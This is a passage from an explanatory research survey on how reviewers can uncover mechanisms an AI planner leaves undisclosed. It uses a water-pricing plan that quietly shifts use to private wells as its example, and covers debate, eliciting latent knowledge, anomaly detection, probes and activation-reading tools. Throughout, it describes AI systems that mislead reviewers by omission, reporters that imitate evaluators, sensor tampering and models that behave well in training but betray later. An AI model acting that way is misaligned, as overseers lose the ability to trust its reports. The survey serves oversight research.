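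For example, the planner might divide the region into 200 districts and claim for each one that households there will not drill wells. The opponent has region-wide figures showing that somebody will drill, but no figures by district, so it can only guess which claim is false, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right. When the reviewers check the district it picks, they will probably find the planner's claim true and decide that the objection has failed.

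*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each part instead of finding the false one. For example, the estimator could give each of 200 districts a 99.5 percent chance of having no new wells. If the districts are independent, the chance that none of them has new wells is about 37 percent. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing power.

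But the same small doubts would defeat a true argument of the same form. The protocol therefore accepts only *stable* arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Plan A's four links would probably pass, since four doubts of half a percent leave the conclusion about 98 percent likely. A plan that needed 200 separate things to go right might not pass, however well the planner understood it. Even so, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the prover-estimator method as a solution for one class of problems.

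Omissions also pose a different problem for debate than false steps do, because a planner that merely leaves out the wells makes no false statement for its opponent to challenge. Reviewers can fix this by requiring the planner to assert that no unlisted mechanism changes total water use by more than, say, 2 units. The opponent can then win with a single counterexample, without searching the planner's argument for a mistake. But the opponent has to know about the wells, so a debate between two copies of the planner has the same blind spots as two copies proposing rival plans.

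### Penalties for omissions found later

Reviewers could also punish a planner when they discover that its plan worked, or did harm, through a mechanism the planner did not disclose. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the planner, and disclosing the wells would mean rejection. If there is a 20 percent chance that somebody later discovers the omission, the penalty must exceed 5 to make disclosure the better choice. A higher chance of discovery would allow a smaller penalty, but the meters would not reveal the omission under Plan B, because they show exactly what the planner predicted.

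It is also unclear which omissions reviewers should penalise. If they penalise only those the planner knew about, they need evidence of what it knew, and the planner does better by not investigating side effects. If they also penalise omissions it didn't know about, the planner has a reason to investigate, but also a reason to avoid unfamiliar plans, where it is more likely to miss something and where reviewers most need its help.

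Grossman shows how a warranty can work without anyone establishing what the seller knew. A car's build quality is hard to describe or verify, but anyone can see when the car has broken down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. In his model, buyers infer that a seller who offers less than full cover has something to hide. The company that operates the planner could likewise agree to pay if the aquifer falls below a certain level within five years. It would owe the money whether or not the planner had modelled private wells, so it would have a reason to check for that omission before making the promise. The reviewers would still have to think of including the aquifer in the contract.

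No later payment or penalty can undo irreversible harm. Households may take 6 to 18 months to switch to private wells, and the damage may become visible only after that. By then the developers may have replaced the planner, and retraining the new one will not restore an aquifer that has become permanently salty. Penalties suit plans that reviewers can carry out in small steps and reverse.

Before approval, the reviewers' main handicap is still not knowing whether a silent planner is informed. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who sometimes find out for themselves whether a firm is informed. The more likely they are to find out, the less bad news the firm can withhold. Any evidence that the planner has modelled private wells would give reviewers the same advantage, provided the evidence doesn't depend on what the planner chooses to tell them.

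## The link to eliciting latent knowledge

Reviewers who suspect that a planner has modelled private wells want to learn something the planner may know but doesn't say. Getting a model to report such knowledge is a general problem in AI safety called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people.

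### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera, and an AI operates its many locks and other devices because people can't coordinate them well enough. The AI contains a *predictor*, which takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

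Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a robber replace it with a fake, or feed the camera a false picture. The video looks the same either way, and the actions are too complicated for people to follow. But the predictor could hardly predict what a tampered camera would show unless it represented the tampering somehow.

Plan B has the same structure, with the meters in place of the camera and the planner's world model in place of the predictor. The meters show a saving, and nobody has tampered with them, but they don't cover the private wells.

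More sensors, such as gauges in the aquifer, would help. Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that defeat any set of sensors. They therefore add a *reporter*, a component that developers train to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues test such proposals in a game where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would fail. One coherent counterexample defeats the method, even if it seems unlikely.

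The main test case in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows into it. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, works out the probabilities of everything else, and reads off the rest of the video. In the test case, people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

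Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. If the predictor's variables place the diamond in a robber's pack, it reports that the diamond is there. The other reporter uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that belief. Christiano and colleagues call it a human simulator, but *imitator* avoids confusion with the simulator in which reviewers test plans.

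Suppose developers train a reporter on price rises in 100 cities built on solid rock, where nobody can drill a well. They ask it how much total water use fell in each city. In one city, metered use fell by 20 units, and the reviewers know that total use fell by the same amount. The translator finds this figure in the world model. The imitator infers it from the meter readings, as the reviewers would. Both answer correctly for all 100 cities. In the dry region, where households can reach groundwater, the translator would answer that Plan B cuts total use by 5 units, while the imitator would answer 20.

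Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If the reviewers overlooked private wells in two of the 100 cities, the imitator would match all 100 of their answers and the translator only 98, so training would favour the imitator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved versions of both points. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI itself considers most probable. Formally, *y* is an honest answer to a question about the variable *Y* if

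Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*,

where *o* is what the AI observes and Pr stands for its own beliefs. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that scores as well as possible is an imitator. If they make none in training but would make some in other situations, the result may still be an imitator, unless something in the training favours honest systems over others that score equally well. The second theorem doesn't show how likely this is. It also leaves room for methods that inspect the AI's internal workings as well as its answers.

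Better training data would catch some imitators. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. If the operator exploited one of a hundred software weaknesses, they would know which one and could label the case correctly. This would catch an imitator of an ordinary observer, but not an imitator of somebody who checks all hundred weaknesses. The developers could also have AI assistants teach people new science before they label anything, and the reporter could then imitate the best-informed people available. This might be enough for Plan B, because an expert who has seen households drill wells could teach the reporter to mention them, but it would not reveal a mechanism that no expert knows.

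*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good each evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model would have to extrapolate from the evaluators in its training to one better than any of them.

### Mismatched concepts

The breaker's hardest counterexample to answer is a mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's. Suppose people replaced their own Bayes net with the one that best predicts the video. That net might have no variable for "diamond", and then nobody would know how to use it to answer questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the AI's variables to human ones *ontology identification*, and they regard it as a crucial part of ELK. They worry less about simple mismatches, such as an AI that represents atoms where people think of solid objects, than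 about messy ones with no short description. They also acknowledge that they can't define a correct translation precisely or explain why one should always exist.

The planner might predict metered use from a single internal quantity that blends plot size, soil depth, household income and the distance to the nearest drilling firm. A translator would have to calculate how much private pumping this quantity implies. An imitator wouldn't need the quantity, because it works in the reviewers' terms from the start. A greater mismatch between the planner's variables and the reviewers' therefore makes only the translator harder to learn. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, so their theorems don't cover this difficulty.

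### A verdict or a mechanism

A reporter in the SmartVault only has to give a verdict, such as whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues explain that if it reports that the video is misleading, the evaluators "wouldn't need to understand how tampering happened" to reject the actions. Reviewers who want to model a plan, however, need to understand how it works. The table compares the two requests for Plan B.

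| Question about Plan B | Translator's answer | Imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is water being saved? | Yes | Yes |
| Does total use fall to 80? | No, to 95 | Yes |
| Where does the 20 go? | 5 units are saved; 15 now come from private wells | Households save all 20 by fixing leaks and watering lawns less |

The first question fails even with an honest reporter, because Plan B does save 5 units. Asking for a number fixes this, as long as reviewers ask about total use rather than metered use.

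One argument for verdicts is that the second question requires the reporter to translate only one quantity, for which the reviewers already have a term. To answer the third, it must also translate the households' decisions, the drilling and the effect of the price on both, and it could get any of these wrong. Reviewers can also often measure how much total use fell after a price rise, but they are less likely to know why. Their labels for mechanisms would therefore contain more mistakes, and training on mistaken labels favours the imitator.

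Reviewers may also find an imitator's false mechanism more convincing than a false "yes", because its story about leaks and lawns is detailed, accounts for all 20 units and is what they would have thought of themselves.

However, reviewers can do little with a verdict that comes without an explanation. If the reporter predicts total use of 95 and the simulator predicts 80, reviewers know that at least one is wrong but not which. If they trust the reporter, they can only reject the plan. Once they know about the wells, they can model them, ask drilling firms about demand, or extend the charge to private pumping. With Plan A, a reporter might correctly predict that supply will reach 100, but reviewers whose own model predicts 80 have no reason to believe it until they learn about recharge.

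A false mechanism is also easier to expose than a false verdict. If households were going to save 20 units partly by fixing leaks, plumbers should have more work within months. Reviewers can check sooner with the withdrawal test, in which they tell the planner to assume that nobody saves water this way. The test would show that something else accounts for 15 of the 20 units. It works even if the reporter is dishonest, because the forecast of metered use comes from the predictor, which developers can train on real meter readings.

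Verdicts are enough in the SmartVault because rejecting a suspicious action loses little when the AI can search for others. But reviewers who rejected every plan with a surprising forecast would lose Plan A and others like it, the kind of plan they most need the planner for. The outcome-based disclosure rule combines the two requests by requiring a mechanism only where the planner's verdict differs from the simulator's.

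ELK research offers less guidance on that second request. Friedl and colleagues cover only questions about the values of variables and mention causal structure as a possible extension. Reviewers can turn part of a mechanism into a question about a value, such as "How much will households pump from private wells?", but only if they already suspect that the mechanism is involved.

### Flagging an unusual reason

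ARC has also looked for a warning that needs no translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with trusted cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers find an explanation of how the predictor arrives at this prediction, perhaps that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new sequence of actions, they check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because the atoms stayed where they were. The method flags the case as an anomaly without identifying the robbery or needing a concept of a fake.

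Such a warning could help reviewers of Plan B because they wouldn't have to ask the right question to get it. Their trusted cases would be the cities on solid rock, where metered use falls because people use less water. Under Plan B, the predictor forecasts the same drop for a different reason, so a working detector would flag the plan before anyone had thought of wells.

But it would probably flag Plan A as well, because summer supply normally comes from rivers and reservoirs, and a fifth of Plan A's supply would come from flooded fields. From either flag, the reviewers would learn only that the planner expects a familiar result by an unfamiliar route. They would still need the mechanisms to learn that one route refills the aquifer and the other drains it.

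A former ARC researcher makes a similar objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots after the diamond, and the AI defends it with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. The researcher doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could both include this defence and exclude tampering. He or she also fears that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off a false alarm.

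ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI has falsified two cameras and researchers delete half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If they delete half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will agree. The former researcher finds the idea clever but incomplete. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of the hiring steps might prevent the tampering entirely. An honest AI that protects the cameras from a robber would also appear to be tampering, because with half its actions deleted the robber would falsify only some of them. The number of subsets to check also doubles with each action, although he expects a faster search to be possible.

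The test would find nothing in Plan B. If the price rose by half as much, metered use would fall by less, and the meter readings would still agree with one another.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on language models they had trained to answer in two ways. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, the faulty rule was to accept a result if its first digit was one too high.

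They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They first trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations, to recognise correct answers, using only Alice's easiest questions. On Bob's hardest questions, the best kind of probe scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.59 for the models' own answers. The models' activations evidently still contained some information about the right answer when the models gave the wrong one, and a probe trained on easy cases could recover part of it. This is mildly encouraging for ELK, although Bob's rules were far simpler than a planner's reasons for choosing a plan.

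Mallen and Belrose also built an anomaly detector that separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.94, but it may have relied partly on the names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names paired with correct answers and 16 paired with the faulty rule, and tested the detectors on names they had not been trained on. Detection generally became harder, in many cases much harder.

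Their simplest detector records the model's activations on trusted easy questions and calculates the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the activations normally vary together. It scores a new set of activations *x* by

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)),

the distance from the average, adjusted for normal variation. With a single activation that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would score 3.

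Johnston and colleagues tried this and many other detectors on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for four of their ten question sets. Both models had learned the faulty rule in each of these four.

| Question set | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
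| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic, but no detector worked for every model and question set. The population results are hard to interpret, because the share of questions whose correct answer was "true" changed completely between the easy and hard sets. The failure on sentiment is clearer, because both models had learned to behave differently there and the average detector did no better than guessing. Detectors that read activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same question sets, so running several of them would add little protection.

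Among detectors that had seen only trusted examples, the best averaged 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, the more capable model. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of the plans that rely on an unusual mechanism and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If 5 of 100 plans rely on one, reviewers get 23 flags, and 19 of them are false alarms. That might be acceptable if a flag only required the planner to explain its plan.

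These detectors look for unusual activations and don't contain an explanation of the normal case. Their mixed record is therefore more evidence against a simple version of ARC's idea than against the idea itself, which can't be tested because nobody has an algorithm for it.

### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a deeper reason detection could fail. A model might produce the same prediction by two different mechanisms, and there might be no practical way to compute which one it used.

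The example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a large number *n* is prime by raising a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and dividing the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes for every choice of *a*, and almost every other number fails for at least one choice. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because, by coincidence, subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560.

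Suppose people knew only the Fermat test and asked an AI for a large prime with some rare extra property. If the property were more common among Carmichael numbers than among primes, the search might well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that cut metered use might return one that shifts use to private wells, and the planner's world model might contain nothing that distinguishes this from a real saving. The planner then could not answer honestly even if it tried. Neither could a reporter, whether reviewers asked for a verdict or a mechanism, and looking inside the network would not help.

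Mathematicians eventually found better tests. One uses the fact that if *n* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1 when divided by *n*. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and 561 therefore cannot be prime. But nobody knows an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one, and people used the Fermat test for a long time before they had this improvement.

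The post's author guesses there is about a 20 percent chance that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a way that would rule out tampering. He knows of no clear case in which they can't be, since good tests for primes exist. If they can't always be told apart, one fallback would be to make sensors so hard to fool that achieving the real goal is easier than fooling them. For the water plans, this would mean measuring the aquifer and the private wells directly, without relying on what the planner knows.

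### ARC's research in 2026

ARC's work has since moved towards a different goal. By June 2026, a member of ARC, speaking only for himself, had described its plans in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. In those plans, anomaly detection is now optional and "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work.

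ARC now mainly aims to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically, and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Developers usually estimate failure rates by running a model on a sample of inputs, which can miss rare failures. ARC wants to calculate the rate from the model's weights instead. For a simple network, its researchers start with the known distribution of inputs and work out how each layer changes it to get the average output without running any examples. They have an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling, on average, for one simple type of network with random weights. They conjecture that an equally good method exists for every type of network, and call this conjecture the Matching Sampling Principle.

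A trained network is not random, so the calculation also needs a description of what the network has learned. ARC hopes to collect this description by watching the structure form during training instead of analyzing the finished network, because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled until no practical analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

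If the approach succeeded, it would tell reviewers more about how safe a planner is than about the causal mechanisms it relied on. They might learn that the planner has a one in a million chance of proposing a disastrous plan, but somebody would first have to define "disastrous" precisely enough to cover outcomes such as a drained aquifer.

The former ARC researcher, writing before this latest account, was pessimistic even about the easier problem of detecting when a fast, untrusted model would disagree with a slow, trusted one, without running the slow one. If the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one searches every possible game, he can't imagine which parts of the first would correspond to parts of the second. He also argues that an AI that always seeks power might behave well in training and betray people later for the same "usual reason". His main worry is that nobody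 knows what the algorithms would look like. He is more hopeful about rough experiments that disturb an AI's inputs or activations and look for signs of deception.

### A predictor that may withhold but would not lie

Unlike ARC, Bengio proposes building a predictor that never acquires a reason to mislead. He outlined the idea in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

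Developers would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem would appear as a fact. If a water company wrote that higher prices save water, the data would record only that the company wrote this. In training, the predictor would have to treat "higher prices save water" as one possible explanation of why the company wrote it, and estimate whether it is true. Reviewers could then ask whether higher prices save water and, if the method worked, get the predictor's own estimate rather than an imitation of what people say.

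The predictor would learn to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that each statement is true given the data and some initial assumptions. Developers would never reward it for the consequences of its answers, so unlike a planner, it would gain nothing from reviewers approving Plan B.

The predictor would answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Most forecasts are uncertain, so reviewers would ask about probabilities. For Plan B, they could ask whether total use has less than a 5 percent chance of staying above 90. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers would be reliable. At worst, it would say "unknown" about something it could have worked out. If reviewers approve a plan only after a confident "true", an "unknown" can't get Plan B approved, though it could keep them from approving Plan A.

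The predictor could also give reasons. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, the predictor estimates how likely each is, and the final answer combines these estimates. The Explainer might propose "Households will switch to private wells". If the predictor gives that a probability of 0.9, and total use stays above 90 with probability 0.95 if they switch and 0.05 if they don't, the answer is

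0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

This comes closer than a verdict to disclosing a mechanism, because the stated reason is used to calculate the answer. But reviewers would see only the statements the Explainer proposed.

All this rests on substantial assumptions. Bengio and colleagues list what rewriting the data must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it. They also assume that the predictor will understand factual statements on subjects where it has seen few verified facts. Bengio says he can't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved variables will drift, and suggests testing for it. An honest predictor can also be wrong. For example, it may confidently approve Plan B if its data contain no sign that prices drive people to private wells.

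The safety argument assumes that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by playing random moves. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training begins, at any given level of training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that both are small but don't prove it. The result covers only harms that require large or coordinated errors, so it excludes honest, isolated mistakes, which could include overlooking private wells.

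Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility result also applies to non-agentic systems like this one. The proposal therefore needs training to favour honest predictors over imitators that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect training to do this because a single fact can explain many people's claims more compactly than a separate account of each, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

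They acknowledge that their design does not fully solve ELK. A predictor might hold beliefs that it can't express in words, and the Explainer might never receive them. If a planner's beliefs about the private wells were like this, reviewers would have to look for them in its activations.

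## Reading mechanisms from the planner's activations

Reviewers who can read a planner's activations don't have to rely on its own explanations. But activations are long lists of numbers, and reviewers need a way to connect those numbers to wells, prices and aquifers. The most complete demonstration of this so far comes from a small neural network that solves puzzles.

### A puzzle-solving network that plans ahead

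In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network learned by trial and error and has no separate model of the game, so any world model is implicit in its weights. Bush and colleagues investigated whether it still works out its later moves in advance.

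The researchers began by guessing which concepts a planning network would need. One was the direction in which the player will next push a box off a given square, and another was the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Each concept has five values for each square: up, down, left, right or never. To get the correct values, they let the network finish each puzzle and recorded what it did.

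They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the activations. In each of its three layers, the network keeps 32 numbers for every square. Writing *g* for these numbers, a probe calculates

score of value *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *w*ₖ is a list of 32 learned weights, and picks the value with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

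A probe might predict the box's likely path from the layout of the board, even if the network had no plan. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes on the board itself. The probes trained on activations scored far higher for both concepts. The score gave all five values equal weight, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the board probes considerably but hardly helped the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square concerned.

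The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had an arrow missing. The network does three rounds of computation before each move, and the routes grew from one round to the next. Several grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before starting, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the extra rounds.

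An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

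| What the researchers redirected | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's route | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network follows the plan decoded with the probes, although the 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Random vectors often produced the long route as well, so reviewers who edit a planner's activations and see its plan change should check whether an arbitrary edit has the same effect.

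### From a pathway to a mechanism

The probes recovered a predicted pathway, but it gave only the order of events, not their times. The researchers had also chosen its concepts beforehand, which they could do because the rules of Sokoban are well known. Reviewers of Plan A who suspected recharge could train a probe for the amount of water beneath the fields, but reviewers of Plan B wouldn't know to train one for private wells.

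Labels would also be harder to get. In Sokoban, a push has exactly one result, so a competent network's moves are a good record of what it expected. A water planner's forecasts can be wrong, so a probe trained on measured water levels might learn to find signs of what actually happened rather than what the planner expected.

Probes that reveal a pathway may not reveal the mechanism behind it. If they show that the planner expects a fuller aquifer in March and productive wells in July, they don't show whether its world model links the two. To find out, reviewers could lower the aquifer level represented in the activations and check whether the predicted yield falls too. This kind of edit has worked for routes on a small grid, but the Sokoban study didn't test it on a chain of physical causes. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game,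 but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Concepts that nobody has named

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person, so it may use concepts that human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts without having to name them first.

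Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for this preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. They searched for a vector *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ for those along a rejected one. (For a concept that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.) Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero.

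They tested the approach on concepts that people had labelled. In one layer, the vectors put unseen examples in the right order 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 percent for strategic themes, and 76 percent for concepts from another chess program, Stockfish.

The researchers filtered the concept vectors found in AlphaZero's own play with two tests. The first was whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second test was whether the concept was new to people. They reconstructed its vector from activations on human games and from activations on AlphaZero's games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better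 reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and solved a new set illustrating the same concepts. They saw 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the percentages are based on few puzzles.

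| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles for the same time, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. One lesson, on combining quiet improvements in piece placement with tactical threats, seems to have worked. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that later exposes the enemy king. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another lesson, on accepting a loss of material to gain space, apparently failed. A grandmaster who had found the right move before the lesson rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle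 because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

The method suits plan reviews in one respect, because a planner also ranks some plans above others. Reviewers could compare its activations on Plan B with those on a rejected plan, extract a vector, and search past records for the cases that score highest on it. If those cases were towns where drilling firms had done well, a reviewer might think of private wells. Schut and colleagues also measured how their new concepts related to familiar ones, and found that one new concept was strongly linked to gaining space. A link between an unnamed vector and groundwater would give reviewers a similar clue.

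Reviewers would still have to turn the clue into a model. A grandmaster can learn to find a move from examples without being able to state a rule, but a simulator needs a variable and an equation. The researchers also scored the grandmasters by whether they agreed with AlphaZero, which made sense because its judgment in chess is better than a person's. Reviewers have no similar reason to assume that the planner is right about water. The method also looks for a single concept behind each choice, while Plan A depends on a chain of four causal links.

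### Words that a language model has not yet written

A planner built on a language model gives reviewers another way to read its mechanisms, because its activations are already connected to a vocabulary. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line before it began writing that line.

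*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a cheap way of finding such words, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the network's final layer, at the current position and later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*. For a new activation *h*, the lens is

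softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the model's own table for converting its final layer into a score for each item in its vocabulary, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. Sorting the results gives a list of words that the activation disposes the model to produce, now or later.

After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", which shows that the planned ending was already influencing the rest of the line.

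The lens also shows intermediate steps in reasoning. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represented "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

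With a tool like this, the reviewers of Plan B might see "wells" or "drilling" without having trained a probe for either. But a list of words doesn't show how the concepts affect each other. "Price", "households" and "wells" could mean that a higher price sends households to wells, or that households with wells don't care about the price. The researchers make the same point about "spider", "legs" and "eight". The lens can also only find concepts that a single vocabulary item can name, and it splits "prompt injection", for example, into two. A mechanism that people have no word for might not show up. Some of the lists make no sense to a reader, though the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

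More worryingly, a model may use one representation to talk about a fact and another to act on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. It could say how many characters a line contained, and could continue the passage with line breaks in about the right place. In the part of the activations that the lens reads, they then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. In one passage, the reported length changed from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its lines where it had before. The pattern held across eleven passages.

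If a planner works the same way, reviewers could delete "recharge" from the readable part of its activations and change the planner's description of Plan A without changing why it chose the plan. The readable part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. The researchers recommend the lens for monitoring but don't claim that every sophisticated plan would have to appear in it.

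### Turning activations into sentences

A sentence can express what a list of words cannot, such as which thing causes which. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate activations into text and back. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The second, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation as *ĥ*. Training reduces the average error

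‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why the second copy is needed. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't directly mark a description right or wrong, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The main training therefore doesn't reward descriptions for sounding right to a person. In ELK, a reporter rewarded that way could learn to imitate its evaluators.

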